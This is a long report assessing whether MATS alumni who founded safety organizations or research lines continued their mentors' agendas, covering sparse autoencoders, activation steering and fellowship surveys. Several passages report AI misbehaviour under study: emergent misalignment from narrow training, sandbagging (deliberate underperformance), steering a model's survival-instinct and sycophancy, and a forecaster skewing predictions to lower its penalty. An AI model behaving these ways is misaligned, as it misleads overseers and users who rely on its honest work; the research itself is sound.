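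It is still largely unknown whether the findings from toy languages extend to natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 groups of features in the language model Gemma-2-9B whose arrangement might represent beliefs, but calls the evidence preliminary. Features can form a triangle even when the points inside it carry no information useful for prediction. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that success on toy languages doesn't show that models track beliefs in real ones, and proposes a harder test. Researchers push one model along one of eight directions while it writes ordinary text, so they know the hidden variable that a reader would have to infer.

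Simplex has shown that its theory predicts the internal structure of small networks in detail, and has found similar results in larger models that process artificial data. It has not yet used the theory to find a dangerous property in a deployed model.

### Simplex's agenda and its unnamed mentor

In its 2024 funding proposal, Simplex proposed to test the theory on more realistic data and networks, build benchmarks for safety techniques, and develop a science of AI systems' cognitive abilities. The benchmarks would help researchers check sparse autoencoders, which they use to pick out the concepts inside a model. Researchers usually have no list of the right answers to check against, but when a network is trained on a known source, they can get part of that list from the update rule.

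The founders named three ways the plan could fail. Important behavior might depend on details of a model's architecture that the theory ignores. The theory describes ideal prediction, and real models fall short of it. Like any approach to interpretability, the theory might not scale to the largest models. Later experiments have partly addressed all three risks but removed none.

Simplex's agenda counts as a departure under the four-point test, even though the mentor's name is missing. Many of the cohort's mentors worked on interpretability, so Simplex's mentor may well have worked on the same problem. But Simplex's theory, computational mechanics, came from Crutchfield's group, and Riechers and Shai had begun applying it to neural networks before the fellowship. The classification would change only if the mentor had already published work based on that theory. Even Hoogland and Murfet, the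 mentors with the most similar style of research, used a different theory, about how a network's parameters change during training rather than how its belief state changes as it processes input.

MATS lists computational mechanics among the research agendas that its fellows "have helped develop". That description fits its application to neural networks, but the theory itself is decades old. Unlike Hoogland, Riechers brought the theory himself. He had published more than 15 papers and turned down a tenure-track post, so he was much further along in his career than most incoming fellows.

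Simplex first sought funding to hire four researchers when it consisted only of its two founders. At the time, it had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Astera Institute, a research nonprofit, later became its main backer. The 2026 paper on factored representations had nine authors, seven of whom worked at Simplex. Riechers and Shai now run their own stream at MATS, where fellows from a later cohort continue their research agenda. Andrew Jun Lee, one of the lead researchers on the language-model study, did that work as a MATS fellow.

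### Leap Labs

Jessica Rumbelow's best-known work from MATS concerned anomalous tokens. A token is a chunk of text that a language model reads as a single unit. In early 2023 Rumbelow and another fellow, Matthew Watkins, found that certain tokens made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave strangely. When they asked a model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, it answered with an unrelated word. This was probably because such strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build the list of tokens but rare in the text it used to train the models, so the models had learned little about them.

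Rumbelow founded Leap Labs within months. The company set out to build general interpretability tools to describe what almost any kind of trained model had learned. This broadened an approach Rumbelow had used as a fellow. The anomalous tokens had turned up during a search for inputs that would make a model produce a particular output, which is a way to investigate a model without assuming beforehand what it contains.

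MATS describes Leap Labs as "a spin out of MATS" but does not name Rumbelow's mentor in its staff and founder profiles, so the test is inconclusive. Leap Labs continues Rumbelow's own fellowship project, but a fellow's project can come from the mentor, the fellow or both.

By winter 2023–24 Rumbelow had returned to MATS as a mentor. In January 2025 Rumbelow was still at Leap Labs and was a co-author, with Hoogland and Murfet, of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Leap Labs' former chief science officer, now at MATS, works on using interpretability for knowledge discovery, or learning about the world from what a model has learned from its data.

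### Theorem and Workshop Labs

Theorem works on program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires. Testing checks only the cases someone thought to try, whereas a proof covers every case the specification describes. The safety argument is that people will not be able to read all the code that AI systems write, but a computer can check a proof that the code meets its specification. The proof is useful only to the extent that the specification describes what people want.

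Before founding Theorem, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal used formal proof in AI safety research. MATS features a paper in which they and several colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a set of numbers. They compared 102 ways of constructing the proofs and found that shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked. Theorem applies formal proof to ordinary software instead of neural networks.

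MATS names another co-author, Thomas Kwa, as the fellow on that paper. In its lists of alumni-founded companies, MATS does not say which of Theorem's founders was a fellow or who the mentor was. Theorem can't be classified without a mentor to compare it with, but it is clearly linked to its founders' earlier work.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded Workshop Labs after writing *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argued that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people, much as some states that rely on oil revenue neglect their citizens. Workshop Labs aims to keep people economically useful by building AI models that individuals can shape with their own knowledge and keep under their own control.

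Laine had earlier led the situational awareness project that Apollo helped with, alongside Owain Evans. That project was research on what models know about themselves, while Workshop Labs addresses a different problem by different means. If Evans was Laine's mentor, the company is a clear departure. But a joint paper doesn't establish mentorship, and MATS's lists don't name a mentor for the company's founders, so Workshop Labs also remains unclassified.

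### The Center for AI Policy

MATS lists John Wentworth as Thomas Larsen's mentor for summer 2022 and Nate Soares as his mentor for the following winter. Both worked on the theory of intelligent systems. Wentworth studies whether different minds will form the same high-level concepts of the world, and Soares led MIRI, the institute most closely associated with agent foundations.

Larsen came to the field through mathematics and, during the fellowship, wrote a detailed overview of safety researchers' different approaches. Larsen continued the fellowship work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress.

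The center had no research agenda, so the test applies to it only loosely. It shared Soares's ultimate concern, preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI. But it lobbied for laws instead of using mathematics to study how goal-directed systems work. This departed from both mentors' research and was a larger change than Hoogland or Riechers made.

It also took Larsen away from an earlier discipline. Jason Green-Lowe, who later led the center, was the one with relevant training. He was a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases. The center has apparently closed.

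### How many continue and how many leave

Together with Apollo and Timaeus, these cases make up seven of the 17 alumni-founded organizations identified so far.

| Organization | Mentor | Verdict | Main source of the first agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Evan Hubinger | Continuation | Hubinger's subject, with Sharkey's interpretability research |
| Timaeus | Evan Hubinger | Departure | Watanabe's theory, through Murfet |
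| Simplex | Not named | Departure | Riechers's field since his doctorate |
| Center for AI Policy | John Wentworth, Nate Soares | Departure, into advocacy | A turn from theory to legislation |
| Leap Labs | Not named | Unclassified | Rumbelow's fellowship project |
| Theorem | Not named | Unclassified | The founders' earlier work on formal proof |
| Workshop Labs | Not named | Unclassified | The founders' essays on AI and the economy |

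Of the six organizations other than the Center for AI Policy, which did no research, one continued its mentor's work, two moved away from it, and three are unclassified. The number that moved away is therefore between two and five.

The unclassified cases are probably not representative of the whole group. Simplex could be classified as a departure without a named mentor because its theory so plainly came from elsewhere. A continuation can only be identified by matching its work to the mentor's published work, which requires knowing who the mentor was. Continuations are therefore more likely than departures to go unclassified, and the two-to-one majority for departures could easily disappear if MATS published the mentor of every founder.

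The founders' earlier disciplines also had less to do with the departures than one would expect from Simplex. Riechers brought his own field with him. Hoogland's physics training may have helped him follow singular learning theory, but the expertise was Murfet's. Mathematics was no preparation for the work Larsen moved into. Simplex and Timaeus each draw on a theory that specialists had developed for years before anyone applied it to AI safety. In both cases, someone saw the connection and went looking for the specialists.

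For both organizations, that person was partly Gietelink Oldenziel, so the two clearest research departures are not independent of each other. Some of what they have in common may come from his habit of writing to strangers about mathematics.

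## Research lines that fellows started inside existing institutions

Fellows can also become research leads without founding an organization, by starting a line of work that an AI company, university group or government institute takes up. MATS names twelve research agendas that its fellows "have helped develop". Four of these agendas belong to people discussed above: developmental interpretability (Hoogland), computational mechanics (Riechers), anomalous or "glitch" tokens (Rumbelow) and evaluating situational awareness (Laine). The other eight are sparse autoencoders, activation engineering, emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting, gradient routing, externalized reasoning oversight, conditioning predictive models and formalizing natural abstractions.

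"Helped develop" can mean anything from inventing an agenda to being third author on someone else's paper. For sparse autoencoders, conditioning predictive models and activation engineering, the papers show fairly clearly who proposed the idea and who did the work. The fellows' contribution to research on emergent misalignment is much harder to establish.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks store concepts in superposition, each concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and researchers need a way to find those directions. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who later joined Apollo's starting team, tried a very simple method at the company Conjecture. For their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations out of known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained a small network called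 a sparse autoencoder to recover the features. They were slightly surprised that it found almost all of them, even when it had room for several times as many features as there were. Their results on a small language model were less clear, and they published early so that others could take up the method.

Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs did so. Their autoencoder takes a list of activations x from inside a language model, turns it into a longer list of coefficients c, and rebuilds the original from those:

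c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one feature's direction, b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts M and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant α, so every feature the autoencoder uses increases the loss.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4). An autoencoder could describe them with two features, pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1), using coefficients of 3 and 4. It could also use one feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8), with a coefficient of 5. Both descriptions are exact, but with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The penalty therefore favors a single feature that matches a common pattern in the data over a combination of several.

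*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied this to two small open models (70 million and 410 million parameters). To score a feature, the researchers had GPT-4 describe the text that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, the learned features scored well above individual dimensions, random directions and older statistical methods, but this advantage almost vanished by the last layer. Individual scores varied a lot, and the first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

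The reconstructions also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. As the researchers varied α, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, and no value stood out as giving the right number of features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a network's activations.

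The paper continues work from an earlier report by Sharkey, which Cunningham and colleagues say motivated theirs. It addresses the same problem with the same theory and method, and Sharkey is its last author, a position that usually goes to a supervisor. The paper is only partly a product of MATS. Cunningham is the only one of its three joint first authors to list MATS as an affiliation, and the acknowledgments mention the program's help to Cunningham alone.

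Sparse autoencoders would probably have caught on without the fellows. In October 2023, within weeks of the fellows' paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported that Anthropic had used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Bricken had commented on Sharkey's report before publication, so the two projects were linked, but Anthropic had a much larger team and its own earlier research on superposition. The fellows' paper still gave people outside the big companies a method they could build on with little compute, since one training run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

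### The return to single neurons

Researchers have since found that the scores can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality measures for trained transformers and for ones with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of what the model learned. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders more narrowly, to find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

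Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish the idea of superposition, raised the larger challenge in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence and can study neurons directly. A neuron can have both positive and negative activations, and Cammarata counts each side separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

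In this account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by responding to one thing and then came to respond to others related to it. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily take it for an arbitrary mixture.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites two critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections produce an answer.

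Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model and found that its loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Anyone trying to explain a single prediction therefore has far more neurons to read in the largest model.

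At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a conclusion close to Cammarata's by a different route. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it contains a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution each time, although the inputs alone suggest two subjects. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

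The autumn 2026 results weaken the original argument for sparse autoencoders, though less than it first appears, because they concern layers that have neurons. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, and their method did worse on layers with neurons. Shone and Dunlap offer an alternative to autoencoders for the residual stream, since each neuron adds a fixed direction to it, but nobody has shown that these directions include everything a good autoencoder would find there.

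Two of the largest interpretability teams no longer focus on fully explaining networks, the broader ambition behind sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems more directly relevant to safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down completely into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior in models that doesn't appear in their written reasoning, and on finding its causes. Sparse autoencoders are still commonly used, but as one tool among several.

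### Conditioning predictive models

Johannes Treutlein joined a research agenda that his mentor, Evan Hubinger, had started at MIRI. Treutlein was a fellow under Hubinger in summer 2022, and recalls in a MATS profile that the program acted as a "matchmaker" and helped him get involved in Hubinger's projects. This led to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which lists its five authors in order of contribution, with Hubinger first and Treutlein third.

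The paper treats a language model as a predictor of what people will find on the internet, much as another system might predict what a camera will show. A prompt serves as evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world would contain it and what text would come next. For example, a user could give it a document from the start of a research project and ask for one from a year later. To answer well, the model would have to predict the research done in between. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models.

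Users can only specify what the model would observe, not what is true. For example, they can tell it that a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but the camera may be showing a fake. The most serious danger is that the model may predict text written by another AI, perhaps one with harmful aims.

Asking a model for better work can make it more likely to imitate an AI instead of a human. Suppose a model predicts that humans will write 95% of future research papers and AIs the other 5%. Suppose also that one human paper in 1,000 is as good as the user wants, but one AI paper in 20 is. The AI share of the papers that are good enough is then 0.05 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 72%, so a user who wanted an excellent human researcher would mostly get an imitation of an AI.

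The paper is conceptual, so it has no experimental results to compare with those for sparse autoencoders. Its proposed remedy is to choose conditions that make a human author more likely.

Treutlein's later work is better evidence of independence. MATS lists a follow-up paper on how to reward honest predictions when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose announcing a probability p for an event makes its true probability 0.2 + 0.6p, and the forecaster's penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Announcing 50% is accurate, with an average penalty of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the event only 80% likely, yet lowers the average penalty to 0.2. A forecaster that only minimizes its average penalty would therefore give an inaccurate forecast.

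This problem affects anyone who hopes to use powerful predictors safely, so the follow-up stays within Hubinger's subject. Treutlein then began a PhD at Berkeley and has worked on alignment at Anthropic, Hubinger's employer, since 2024. The original agenda, for which Hubinger was the research lead, is a clear continuation.

### Contrastive activation addition

Nina Panickssery, a fellow under Hubinger in summer 2023, led the paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). She and her colleagues changed a chatbot's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity as it generated text.

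To make the vector, they took multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a certain behavior and the other showed its opposite. They ran each question through the model twice, ending once with each answer letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. The vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer showing the behavior) − a(question, opposite answer)]

where N is the number of questions and a gives the activations at one chosen layer. Because the two versions differ only in the final letter, most of what is particular to the question cancels out. The researchers then added the vector to strengthen the behavior or subtracted it to weaken it. When they asked a small Llama 2 model what it thought of eating only dessert for every meal, adding the sycophancy vector made it call this a great idea, and subtracting the vector made it object on grounds of health.

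The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the answer showing each behavior, over 50 questions that the researchers did not use to build the vectors.

| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
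| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Steering had a large effect on most behaviors. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy here, although Panickssery and colleagues claimed consistent steering for all the behaviors. Steering also worked on top of instructions in the prompt. Asking the model to be corrigible raised its corrigibility score to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. Larger vectors made the writing worse.

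The idea came mainly from Alexander Turner, the paper's last author. Earlier that year, Turner and colleagues had introduced activation addition, which used the difference between a single pair of prompts. They tested it on one older model, and it did not work consistently across behaviors or prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduced the noise, and Panickssery's team showed that the method worked on newer, safety-trained models.

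The paper builds on Turner's theory that a model represents a behavior as a direction one can add or subtract. It departs from the published work on deception by Hubinger, the fellow's mentor, which did not include that theory. Hubinger was still a co-author, and most of the questions came from Anthropic.

Other researchers soon took up the method. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended the tests to a 70-billion-parameter model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identified a basic weakness. The method adds the same amount whether or not the model is already showing the behavior, so the vector's size doesn't fully determine the result.

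Panickssery joined Anthropic and has mentored several cohorts of fellows at MATS and elsewhere, which is direct evidence of leading research. The steering paper shows a fellow greatly improving a method within an agenda that someone else had started.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Owain Evans's group reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. A company that trains a model for one task could therefore change the model's character in ways that tests of that task would miss.

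Later researchers have studied when and why emergent misalignment happens. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well while doing less damage elsewhere. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward, so the original model partly determines where the damage falls.

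Evans has mentored at MATS, so fellows plausibly did much of the original work. But MATS lists the agenda without naming any fellow, so the list doesn't show whether one of them noticed the effect, ran experiments that Evans had planned, or joined once the result was known. The case has to remain unclassified because a fellow would deserve credit for starting the agenda only if they noticed the effect; otherwise, Evans or a colleague would.

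### Alumni who lead teams

Joseph Bloom was a fellow under Nanda in the winter 2023–24 cohort and wrote SAE Lens, a software package for working with sparse autoencoders. Bloom is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Bloom's team recently published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

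Bloom's work began close to Nanda's and has since widened. Bloom's team still works on interpretability, but it also studies loss of control and how well people can monitor models. A government institute has its own priorities, so Bloom may not have chosen sandbagging as a subject. But an employer with other candidates trusted Bloom to run a team, which is stronger evidence of leadership than co-founding a two-person organization.

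Most alumni in MATS's profiles who work at large institutions have titles such as "research scientist" or "member of technical staff". It is hard to tell from these titles whether someone sets a research direction or carries out another person's plan, so a count of alumni research leads based on them would be very unreliable and could be too high or too low.

### Whether staying makes continuation more likely

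| Agenda | Main source of the idea | Fellow's part | Relation to the mentor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | Cunningham, joint first author | Continuation |
| Conditioning predictive models | Hubinger | Treutlein, third of five authors | Continuation |
| Contrastive activation addition | Turner | Panickssery, first author | Departure from Hubinger |
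| Emergent misalignment | Evans's group | Not named | Unclassified |

Two of the three agendas that can be classified continued the mentor's work, compared with one of the three research organizations that can be classified. We would expect a difference in this direction because an institution hires people partly for how well their work fits its own, and its colleagues, software and computing power make its existing agenda the easiest to pursue. Someone whose idea doesn't fit any existing institution has more reason to start an organization.

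There are far too few cases to confirm this pattern. If both groups continued at the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about half the time. Researchers would need roughly 30 cases in each group to reliably detect a true difference of two thirds against one third, more than all the alumni-founded organizations identified so far.

The comparison is also biased toward finding that fellows who stay inside an institution continue their mentors' work. Founders usually publish their own agenda, but these fellows mostly write papers with their mentors, and a joint paper naturally resembles the mentor's other work. Treutlein's paper with Hubinger, for example, was very unlikely to depart from Hubinger's other work.

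Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which places them with the company's own staff, have both continued Anthropic's research and challenged it. Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, led a project to improve the J-lens, an Anthropic tool for reading the concepts in a model's intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). In her fellowship project on neurons, Jasmine Shone disputed some of the reasons that Anthropic's researchers had given for abandoning them.

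A fairer test would start with everyone in a few cohorts instead of the best-known agendas. It would take the first paper each alumnus led without their mentor as a co-author and compare it with what the mentor had published by the end of the fellowship. MATS already knows who mentored whom, and the papers are public.

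## What the fellowship contributed to the founding

The fellowship's contribution should be measured counterfactually, as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the fellowship. A founder can leave a mentor's line of work and still owe the organization to the fellowship. It is also possible that a founder who continued the mentor's work would have done so anyway, since someone who wanted to study deceptive models could have read Hubinger's posts without joining MATS.

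A fellowship's contribution can be smaller than the whole organization. If Apollo would have started a year later without MATS, then MATS contributed roughly one year of Apollo's work. The contribution also depends on what the founders would have done instead. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub, hoping to find a mentor there. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing otherwise. About 24% said alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with one, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside the field.

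A fellowship can give a founder co-founders, judgement about which problems to work on, a reputation that persuades funders, and time free from other work.

### Co-founders

On MATS's home page, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His reason is that founders have to know and trust one another, and it is hard to find people with similar agendas who are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS, he and his future colleagues could watch one another's research develop before anyone had to commit. He does not mention Hubinger or Hubinger's agenda.

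Praise is to be expected because MATS chose which testimonials to publish, but Hobbhahn describes a specific way the program helped, and his account fits what Apollo Research said at the time. In its launch post, Apollo called its starting team unusually large and expected this to work because many members had already worked together, though it did not say where.

Hoogland, by contrast, calls MATS the "inflection point" that set him up to become a technical safety researcher and praises it for bringing early-career people into the field, but he mentions neither co-founders nor Hubinger. The fellowship's contribution to Timaeus therefore looks less direct. It brought Hoogland into the field, and the 2023 summit and Timaeus followed. Because there were several steps between the fellowship and the founding, it is more plausible that something else could have led to Timaeus.

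Of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The gap is only about seven people, so it's weak evidence that peers mattered more. Through the program, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about.

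These figures show only that the program often produces the sort of relationship Hobbhahn describes, since most collaborators never start an organization together. Kidd has written that fellows with earlier safety research experience generally found MATS much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. Hobbhahn was one such fellow, having already done independent alignment research.

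The survey also let alumni report other outcomes in their own words. One wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. MATS did not name this person, who may have been Hobbhahn, so the reply can't count as independent confirmation. Another respondent, probably Hoogland or a fellow organizer, reported organizing two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment. This person answered that the conferences probably would not have happened in any form without MATS, that MATS sped them up by less than six months, and that MATS sped them up by more than six months. These answers can't all be true of one event. The respondent may have been thinking of the two conferences separately, or may not have known which answer was right.

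### Research judgement

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, gives a fuller history of Hobbhahn's path in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Hobbhahn began safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. He then paused his PhD and took part in MATS. He concluded that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing models for it, and started Apollo. Bergal used the AI model Claude to summarize people's stories, then lightly edited the summaries.

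This order of events suggests that MATS influenced Hobbhahn's choice of problem as well as his choice of colleagues. That influence would explain why a fellow who was publishing on interpretability founded an organization whose agenda matched Hubinger's so closely. Hubinger therefore probably contributed more than the testimonial implies. Still, Hobbhahn could have got the idea from Hubinger's public posts, which could not have given him colleagues who trusted him.

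Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, credits the program more explicitly for his judgement. He estimates that he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. He says that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to reason when none of your hypotheses is exactly right, because he liked the mathematics. His estimate is a guess, but his account of what he would have done instead is specific and plausible. Because the organization he founded is a lobbying group, his case doesn't show that the program taught him to direct research.

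A fellow's judgement may also come from people other than the mentor. One respondent to the 2024 survey most valued absorbing the outlook of experienced researchers, mainly through mentorship. Another formed a picture of the field from seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties, and found it hard to credit anyone in particular.

Fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their own improvement on ten-point scales. MATS reported average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth, 1.35 in research taste (judgement about research direction) and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change, an account of how their work would reduce risk. The two smallest gains were in the skills a research lead needs most. It's hard to know what a gain of 1.35 points means in practice, so the order of the gains is more informative than their size.

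Mentors in that cohort thought 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or about nine people, could found a new safety research organization. This rating describes what fellows could do by the end of the program, and some may have been equally capable when they arrived.

### Reputation and time

Founders have to raise money before they have results. In the 2024 survey, 49% of alumni said MATS had helped them in hiring rounds by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning credentials that employers easily recognize. Those credentials might also impress funders, but MATS asked only about jobs.

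At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle, and funding had become a bigger obstacle than at the start. Getting help with writing grant proposals was among the difficulties that had decreased most. A personal connection may have mattered more than a credential for Apollo and Timaeus, since Hubinger later helped to fund both.

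The time a fellowship gives founders is easier to replace, because a grant can also pay for it. Hobbhahn already had a grant before he came to MATS. 30% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey said they would have joined the program without a stipend, so at least some had other ways to support themselves.

The extension probably contributes more to founding an organization than the main program does. Fellows who stayed for the spring 2024 extension told MATS that after ten weeks they had only started to build momentum and were far from publishable results. One called the extension the most valuable part because it left more time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. Hoogland also took part in an extension.

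A fellowship also takes time from other work. Some respondents to the 2024 survey complained that the research proposal and the talk had cut into their research, and others thought they would have become better engineers by staying in their old jobs. One found the experience slightly negative overall and became less involved in the field afterward.

### How far to trust the surveys

About 85 of the roughly 157 eligible alumni did not answer the 2024 survey. The table shows how much their answers could change the results.

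| Answer | Respondents who gave it | All alumni, if none of the missing 85 agree | All alumni, if all of them agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peers were the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value | 82% | 38% | 92% |
| Mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value | 72% | 33% | 87% |
| Met a research collaborator | 63% | 29% | 83% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the true figures are probably lower than the reported ones, because alumni who enjoyed the program and stayed in the field have more reason to answer a survey about it.

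AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, whose directors are alumni of the camp. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) received replies from 24 people, about 10% of all participants. Four of the 24, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the share falls to 4 of all 249 participants, or 1.6%.

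Holton and Yagudin also traced 101 participants themselves, whether or not these people had answered the survey. They found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed direction. They considered this the most reasonable figure, and it is about half the survey's. A similar exercise for MATS might reduce its figures by more or less than half, because MATS is longer and more selective, and its survey had a much higher response rate.

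Tracing people makes up for missing replies, but someone still has to guess what each person would have done without the fellowship. Self-reports also rely on such guesses. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a very weak claim. Respondents also knew the survey was about MATS, which would have encouraged them to think of ways it helped.

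Coefficient Giving avoided that prompt in a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. According to Bergal, six named MATS, 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate for MATS, because the program was less than two years old at the start of 2023 and most of the 329 had probably never taken part. They do show that few people in the wider field considered MATS a main influence on their careers at that point.

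Surveys of all alumni are a poor guide to founders. In a discussion of the summer 2023 program, MATS replied that the top one to five fellows plausibly accounted for most of the impact. If so, an average over 72 people could look excellent or mediocre whether or not the program had produced a founder like Apollo's. For Apollo, Hobbhahn's testimony is better evidence than any of the percentages.

### AI Safety Camp's claim to Apollo

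Both MATS and AI Safety Camp count Apollo among their results. The camp lists six alumni there, including two co-founders. It had published this figure by January 2024, when Apollo had at most about 15 employees, so camp alumni made up at least two fifths of the staff. The camp's 2025 appeal for donations also listed a founder of Leap Labs, which MATS describes as its own spin-out, and two Timaeus employees.

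The camp does not name the two Apollo co-founders. The best testimony to its influence on Apollo comes from Lucius Bushnaq, one of Apollo's eight starting members. In a comment on the camp's earlier appeal, he wrote that the camp's sixth edition got him into the field and that he knew of no other formal program that could have replaced it. He also wrote that the research he did there still influenced Apollo's work. The Long-Term Future Fund later gave $125,000 to that edition's project on modularity, the division of a network into separate parts. Holton and Yagudin judged Bushnaq the most impactful of the researchers who called the camp pivotal.

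However, Bushnaq's testimony is about his own career. Apollo might well have started without him, but with a weaker interpretability program. The camp has published no statement from either co-founder that Apollo depended on it. It has therefore given less evidence than MATS that Apollo would not exist without its program, but it has a better claim to credit for part of Apollo's early research.

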